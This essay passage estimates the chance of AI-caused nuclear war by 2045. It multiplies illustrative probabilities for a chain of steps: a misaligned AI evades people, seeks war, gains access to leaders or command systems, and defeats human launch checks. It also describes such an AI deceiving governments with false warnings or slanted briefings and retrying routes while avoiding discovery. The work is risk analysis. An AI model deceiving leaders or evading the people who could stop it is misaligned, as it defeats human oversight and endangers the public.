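No superpower war has grown out of a smaller war since 1945, which might suggest that the chance is very low. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, explain why that does not follow. They multiply how often smaller wars occur by three further quantities:

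chance that great powers back opposite sides × chance that this creates escalation pressure × (1 − chance that they de-escalate)

If the powers nearly always de-escalate, there may be no wars between them even when the pressure to fight is high. Suppose that the Cold War had 40 proxy wars, that a quarter of them led to a dangerous confrontation, and that the superpowers had a 95 percent chance of defusing each one. The chance that none of the ten confrontations became a war would be 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. If only one of the 40 proxy wars had led to a confrontation, the chance of no war would be 95 percent. The absence of a superpower war is therefore consistent with both cases, although it fits the second somewhat better.

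If AI made de-escalation harder, lowering its success rate from 95 to 80 percent, the chance of at least one war would rise from 40 to 89 percent in the dangerous world and from 5 to 20 percent in the calmer one.

Kempkey and colleagues think the Cold War was dangerous. They cite 1,152 moderately serious American false alarms from 1977 to 1984. They also cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power had promised to defend an ally, which found that the promise failed to deter an adversary 41 percent of the time. This evidence shows frequent trouble, but not that each incident brought the superpowers close to war, because officers dismissed most alarms quickly and not all of the 58 cases were superpower confrontations. Kempkey and colleagues also give good reasons why de-escalation worked. Leaders had hours to decide and direct lines to each other, and the great powers could restrain the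 smaller allies they were arming.

They judge whether AI would raise or lower each parameter, but they do not assign values to the parameters or estimate the size of the changes. They do not model the possibility that smaller wars increase the risk of losing control of AI, because putting numbers on it would give a false impression of precision. The same objection applies to any estimate of the probability of an AI-induced war, but an illustrative calculation can still show where people disagree.

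### An illustrative chain

Four things have to happen for AI to cause a nuclear war by 2045. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, and each assumes that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Low | High | Low result if only this step takes its high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable misaligned AI exists and people fail to stop it | 10% | 50% | 1 in 400,000 |
| It tries to cause a war, or knowingly accepts a serious risk of one | 1% | 30% | 1 in 67,000 |
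| It gains access to leaders, sensors or command systems, or to the information they use | 10% | 50% | 1 in 400,000 |
| Human checks fail and a state launches | 0.5% | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| All four | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 133 | |

The high estimate is 15,000 times the low one. Doubling the probability of any single step doubles the result, so the least certain step affects the estimate most, and here that is motive. The low value for motive is based on a system that would do better to wait, while the high value allows for one with a narrow goal. Someone who trusted officers less, or was less sure about them, might find that the last step mattered most.

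The high result, 0.75 percent, is about a seventh of the experts' 5 percent estimate for a nuclear catastrophe from any cause by 2045, a share that is at least possible. But it is three-quarters of the superforecasters' 1 percent estimate, so accepting both numbers means believing that most nuclear risk comes from misaligned AI. It seems more likely that the high values are too high, or that the superforecasters gave little thought to AI.

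We could estimate the probability of extinction by multiplying the probability of war by the 2 and 7 percent from the tournament, which gives about 1 in 100 million for the low case and 1 in 2,000 for the high case. Those percentages probably leave out a hostile AI system that survives the war and do not cover disempowerment.

### Objections to multiplying

The steps are correlated, which is easy to forget when assigning probabilities to them. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be very capable or less capable. A very capable system has a 90 percent chance of gaining access and an 18 percent chance of getting past human checks, while a less capable one has chances of 10 and 2 percent. The averages are 50 and 10 percent, which multiply to 5 percent, but the true chance of passing both steps is 8.2 percent because the same systems tend to pass both. More capable systems could also have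 less motive to start a war, since a system able to deceive a government might be able to gain control without one. Accounting for these correlations could therefore raise or lower the overall estimate.

Splitting an event into many steps also tends to make it look too unlikely. People are reluctant to call a step 98 percent certain, and multiplying many cautious numbers gives a result close to zero. Suppose we divide the failure of human checks into five steps: the duty officer believes the warning, senior officers agree, the president believes them, the president orders a launch, and the crews obey. If each step has a 50 percent chance, the chance of all five is 3 percent. But senior officers may well defer to a duty officer who is convinced, and crews know too little to question a valid order. If the steps were 50, 90, 90, 50 and 98 percent, the chance would be 20 percent. Leaving out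 a necessary step has the opposite effect and makes war look too likely. An estimate might omit, for example, the other government's failure to convince the president that it has not attacked.

A capable adversary could also try more than one route, or try again. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 9.6 percent chance of at least one success. But if each failure had a 50 percent chance of getting the system discovered and stopped, its overall chance of success would be only about 2 percent, however many times it tried. Trying three routes at once would add less than three independent attempts, because a false warning, a slanted briefing and an unexplained equipment failure might all have to convince the same president. The chain also covers only one AI system. If several were misaligned, stopping one would not end the attempts.
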